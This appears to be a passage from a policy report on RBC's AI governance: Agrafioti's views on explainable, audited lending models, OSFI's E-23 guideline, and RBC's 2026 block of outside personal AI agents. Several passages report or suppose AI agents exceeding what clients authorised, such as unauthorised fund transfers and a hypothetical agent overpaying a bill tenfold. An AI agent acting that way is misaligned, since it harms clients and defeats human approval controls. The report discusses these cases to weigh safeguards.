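Conflict-of-interest rules offer some protection. Under ISED's *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence*, individual members must advise in a personal capacity, may not represent their employers, and should withdraw from a discussion where they have a conflict. The minutes must record each withdrawal. But the government publishes only summaries, which generally don't name the members who spoke, so the public can't easily check whether the rules work.

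Janssen defends the presence of companies, while Scassa is mostly concerned about who was missing, so the government could satisfy both by appointing a wider range of people. The National Council partly does this. It includes Bengio and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance, but none of the affiliations that Riehl listed is with a union or a human rights group.

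## What Agrafioti has said about AI governance and risk in finance

Agrafioti set out most of her known views on AI governance between 2020 and 2022. The fullest account is her winter 2020 interview with Rotman Insights Hub. She also made a statement at the RESPECT AI launch on October 1, 2020, and wrote an opinion piece for the Globe and Mail with Alex LaPlante. RBC summarised the piece without giving its date, but the summary includes a figure from the launch survey, so the piece probably dates from October 2020 or later. She wrote her latest dated article, on diversity, for BetaKit in July 2022 as head of RBC Borealis.

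Agrafioti has no readily available statements from 2025 or 2026 on generative AI, AI agents or regulation. Ross and McKay spoke for the bank on AI risk in 2026, but their views are not necessarily hers.

### Why a bank must explain a decision

In the Rotman interview, Agrafioti argued that a bank cannot grant or refuse credit "without understanding exactly why the algorithm made the decision". She reasoned that lending seriously affects people's lives and that a bank won't last without its clients' trust. She contrasted banks with technology companies that release new tools and wait to see if there is a backlash. She also admitted that her standard was hard to meet because virtually all of the great machine learning models of the time were unexplainable.

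The main difficulty is that an explanation produced after a decision may not match how the model reached it. Developers can build a simpler model, called a proxy, to imitate the original, but an explanation based on the proxy can be wrong even when the two models' decisions closely match.

Suppose a model refuses every applicant with less than two years of credit history and approves everyone else. Of 100 applicants, 30 have short histories, and 27 of them also owe more than 40 per cent of their income. Only five of the other 70 owe that much. The model calculates the length of each history from thousands of transactions, so the bank's proxy misses the real rule and instead refuses anyone who owes more than 40 per cent of their income. The proxy matches 92 of the model's 100 decisions (27 refusals and 65 approvals), so it looks reliable.

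An applicant with one year of credit history and debts of 45 per cent is told she owes too much. She pays her debts down to 30 per cent, applies again a few months later, and the model refuses her again. The false explanation could also hide a bias, because many people with short credit histories are newcomers to Canada.

The bank could have caught the error by running the model again with her debts set to 30 per cent and everything else unchanged. It could also have used a model simple enough to read directly, though that model might have been less accurate. Agrafioti doesn't appear to have said which approach a lender should use. Explaining the part that ATOM, RBC's model trained on clients' transactions, plays in credit offers would test her position more than anything she discussed in 2020, but she has made no public statement on how RBC does this.

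OSFI, the federal banking regulator, has a looser standard. Its *Guideline E-23* (2025), which covers how financial institutions manage the risks of their models, takes effect on May 1, 2027. It lets a bank vary its explainability requirements with a model's purpose, its autonomy, the regulations that apply and the possible effect on customers. A bank may approve a model with known weaknesses if it has other safeguards or can justify the choice. The guideline does not ban any type of model, according to OSFI's *Backgrounder*.

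That flexibility makes sense for a model that sorts financial news, where an unexplained mistake does little harm. Agrafioti's standard is better for loans, provided the bank checks its explanations against the model.

### Where bias enters and when to audit for it

Agrafioti said in the same interview that nobody should assume data is objective. People make biased decisions, and models are trained on records of those decisions. The way a business collects its data can add more bias. She considered lending one of the most critical areas because a bank may hold records from a time when nobody was looking for bias. For example, if loan officers once turned away good applicants from a neighbourhood, the bank would have few records of people there repaying loans, and a model would have little data to support approving new applicants from that area.

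In 2020, Agrafioti said banks should ensure "beyond a doubt" that a model used in a sensitive area has no bias, which she said meant making it explainable. No test can prove that a model has no bias, partly because measures of fairness can conflict. An explainable model can also be unfair. For example, a lender that openly deducted points for certain postcodes could give a true reason for every refusal. OSFI asks institutions to understand and manage the biases in their data, which is more achievable.

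Agrafioti's article with LaPlante was more practical. They argued that companies should audit their AI for bias at every step, not just at launch. For a lending model, that could mean checking which groups are missing from the data, comparing the trained model's errors across groups, and repeating the comparison once real clients are applying. Auditing early also helps because a developer can fix a gap in the data more easily before building a model on it.

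Agrafioti and LaPlante offered RESPECT AI as the answer to concerns about cost, but even with free code, a small company needs someone who can run the tests and interpret the results.

The proposal, at least as RBC summarised it, also did not specify who should do the auditing. Developers who audit their own model have a reason to stop looking for problems once it passes. OSFI expects a model's reviewers to be independent of its developers, though both may work for the same bank.

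Agrafioti also blamed some of AI's problems on development teams whose members think alike. She told Rotman that a wider range of voices had led her institute to some very interesting ideas, but she gave no examples. In BetaKit in 2022, she argued that the industry could not push for innovation without considering representation.

### Who answers for a model

Agrafioti said in 2020 that her institute had people responsible for the ethical use of AI. She wanted organisations to designate experts who would evaluate a product before anything went wrong. She argued that much of the public's pushback against AI was aimed at technical teams that had no accountable person or process for judging risk. At the RESPECT AI launch, she again called responsible AI critical to trust and accountability, according to RBC.

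Agrafioti didn't tell Rotman whether her ethics reviewers could stop a product, and she doesn't appear to have addressed the point since. Reviewers who can't stop a product may end up taking the blame for it without preventing any harm.

Guideline E-23 deals with it by dividing responsibility among several roles. The owner coordinates a model's development, use and monitoring. The developer builds it, the reviewer checks it, and the approver can authorize its use. The bank must record who holds these roles for every model that carries more than negligible risk. It must also rate each model's risk, and a higher rating means closer review and a more senior approver. If the invented lender had followed these rules, it could have found out who reviewed and who accepted the faulty explanation.

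The refused applicant would gain less, because the guideline gives clients no right to an explanation. OSFI defines model risk by the harm to the institution, such as financial losses or damage to its reputation. The guideline calls for explanations to reach the "appropriate stakeholders", but it defines a model's stakeholders as people and units involved in developing, using or governing it. A bank could therefore comply and still send a vague refusal letter. Agrafioti's argument from trust sets a higher standard, because she based the duty to explain on the bank's relationship with its clients.

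### What government should require

In the Globe and Mail, Agrafioti and LaPlante described Canada's banks and financial regulators as natural early adopters of ethical AI because the sector has long had rules to keep AI safe. They wanted regulated industries to share their practices with other businesses, and called for technology that exposes bias, more diversity in the industry and its data, and public education about AI. RBC's summary of the article includes no call for a new law.

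OSFI has become less confident that the existing rules are enough. *Canada's banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks* (Chouiekh, 2026) reports that its superintendent, Peter Routledge, said on October 7, 2026 that OSFI had moved from a largely hands-off approach to considering minimum standards. He was worried about powerful models that criminals could use for cyberattacks and about autonomous agents with little human oversight. OSFI has no draft of this "safety code" yet, but a consultation could begin as early as spring 2027. Routledge also said that Canadian banks were generally prepared for AI risks, which gives Agrafioti's argument some support.

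The new E-23 guideline takes effect in May 2027. Until then, RBC remains under the 2017 guideline for deposit-taking institutions that it will replace (Austin and Ariganello, 2026, *New E-23 Model Risk Management Guidelines*).

In 2020, the federal working group that Agrafioti co-chaired proposed that the law recognise industry standards. This is the closest she has come to taking a position on legislation. She was willing to support the group's report as co-chair, but she might have written something different alone.

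Agrafioti appears to have taken no public position on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The federal government introduced the bill in June 2022 to regulate AI in the private sector, and it died in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended. She does not appear to have testified when the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology heard witnesses on the bill. She may have advised the government on it privately through the Advisory Council on AI.

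### Ross and McKay on AI agents

When RBC launched RESPECT AI in 2020, Ross said that ethical AI was "the only way we do business". He was more specific in March 2026, a month after he took charge of the AI Group, when he told Chouiekh that many fears about AI were legitimate and that it could reduce jobs in some areas. He also said that RBC would not put AI agents "directly in front of a client" in wealth management without a human intermediary. This commitment covered only one division, and Ross described it as the position for now. An intermediary is also only useful if they have the time and knowledge to overrule the agent.

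By October, the concern was AI agents that clients bring from outside the bank. Ross told Chouiekh that RBC would not give agents such as Meta's Muse access to its systems without sufficient safeguards. The bank had to be able to prevent unauthorised activity and establish who was responsible when something went wrong.

Responsibility for an AI agent's mistakes is hard to assign. RBC promises in *Always Practice Safe Banking* to repay clients for certain unauthorised transactions, including those caused by fraud or by the negligence of the bank or its service providers. Suppose a client gives an agent her password and asks it to pay a C$200 phone bill, but it sends C$2,000. Nobody defrauded her, the bank followed a valid instruction, and the agent's maker does not work for RBC. The client, the bank and the maker could each argue that someone else should cover the loss.

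McKay said that same week that RBC was considering blocking Muse. Within days, on October 27, RBC told customers it had decided to block outside personal agents because of concerns about fraud and consumer harm, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026). The block covers online banking and any other RBC service that requires clients to log in. McKay wrote on LinkedIn that evening that "trust will matter as much as capability" if AI is to spread through the economy, BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026) reported.

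Naim Kazmi, who runs technology and operations, and Erica Nielsen, who runs personal banking, explained the decision in a memo to staff. They wrote that the decision followed a full security review and that agents might act beyond what customers expected or expose the bank to legal liability. These details come from 凤凰网's *加拿大最大银行对AI下封禁令* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting.

Other banks have done much the same. BMO said on October 28 that it does not permit agents to use its digital services, and TD announced its own restrictions on November 4, according to Forster's *The promise and perils of using AI agents for banking* (2026). The Canadian blocks came after American banks reported unauthorised activity by agents, according to MobileSyrup's *Canadian banks blocking AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). That month, the head of the American brokerage Charles Schwab said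 his company was stopping unauthorised agents that tried to move clients' money. This is good evidence that the danger is real, although it comes from outside Canada.

Marotta (2026) reports in *RBC chief executive turns to AI to help inform his daily agenda* that McKay starts each morning with a briefing from agentic AI tools he designed himself. RBC is also building a governance layer to reduce the risks of agentic AI, according to WatersTechnology's *Blue water rafting*.

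The difference is that a bank can limit what its own agent may do and switch it off, but it has no such control over an agent that a client chooses. *Underperforming AI agents at big banks face a very human pressure* (Brownell, 2026) reports that an executive at ServiceNow, a software company that works with Canada's big banks, said the banks were already turning some AI tools off. RBC can also audit its suppliers, and Chouiekh (2026) reported in December, in *Cyber threats and fintech competition loom over Canada’s biggest banks*, that it is doing more of this because McKay sees weaknesses at outside partners as a security risk.

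Ross's question about liability resembles Agrafioti's 2020 argument that someone should be accountable before a product causes harm. However, Agrafioti was talking about an organisation's own products, and she doesn't appear to have commented on the block.

### International advice and open banking

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, published draft advice on June 10, 2026, titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It proposed that firms consider requiring human approval for an AI agent's transactions above a set amount, restricting agents' direct access to payment systems, and keeping records of the agents' actions, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. The FSB also warned that an agent with access to sensitive data can be risky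 even on a minor task, according to FStech's *FSB urges financial institutions to impose strict controls on AI deployment*.

The FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final version that October. It said firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). It also urged institutions to verify agents' identities and restrict their access to sensitive information. OSFI supported this work. With a trigger at C$500, the agent in the phone bill example could have paid C$200 on its own, but the mistaken C$2,000 payment would have needed the client's approval.

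The advice is not binding. According to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, supervisors may still come to use it to judge whether institutions meet their existing obligations. The advice mainly covers AI that financial institutions adopt themselves, and E-23 covers the models that an institution uses. Neither settles whether RBC should admit a client's agent.

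Open banking rules could help settle it. Under open banking, a client can tell a bank to share data securely with an approved company, without giving that company a password. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union broadly require banks to allow this. Canada has no comprehensive rules, and even its proposed regulations would cover only access to data, not payments made by an agent.

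Many Canadian financial apps therefore rely on screen scraping. The client gives an app her banking password, and the app logs in as her and copies her information. This breaks the terms of service at some big banks, but they have generally been reluctant to block it because so many customers depend on the apps. An agent that logs in with a client's password raises the same privacy problem and can also move her money. Because the password lets the agent do anything she can do, the bank cannot easily let it see a balance but not make a payment.

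### Whether the block also protects RBC from competitors

RBC has a commercial reason to keep outside agents away from its clients, because an agent that can see someone's accounts could recommend a cheaper loan or a better savings rate at another bank. McKinsey's *How gen AI agents threaten retail banks’ customer relationships* warned that agents could become the main link between banks and their customers within three to five years. Laurent Ferreira, chief executive of National Bank, expects AI to bring more competition and slimmer margins in retail banking (Chouiekh, 2026, *National Bank CEO warns AI alone won’t give banks a lasting edge*). The Chinese account of RBC's memo described the dispute as a contest between banks and AI platforms over access to accounts.

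McKay had already complained to investors that Facebook (now Meta), Amazon, Netflix and Google were "getting between us" and the bank's customers, then profiting by selling advertising and search data back to the banks, according to The Logic's *FANGs forays into banking seen as threat by RBC’s CEO*. Muse would again put Meta between the bank and its customers, with far more detailed data on what people earn and spend.

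None of this proves that competition drove the decision. Banks have mostly tolerated screen scraping by financial apps, including some that compete with them, and they acted against agents only after reports of unauthorised activity in the United States. Security concerns also justify the block for now, because RBC cannot reliably limit what an agent does once it has a client's password.

That case will weaken as the technical problem becomes easier to solve. If agents could identify themselves and clients could limit them to viewing an account, a complete ban would be hard to defend on security grounds alone. Ross insists on sufficient safeguards, which implies that RBC would admit outside agents under some conditions. The bank could address suspicion about its motives by publishing those conditions and holding its own agents to the same limits.
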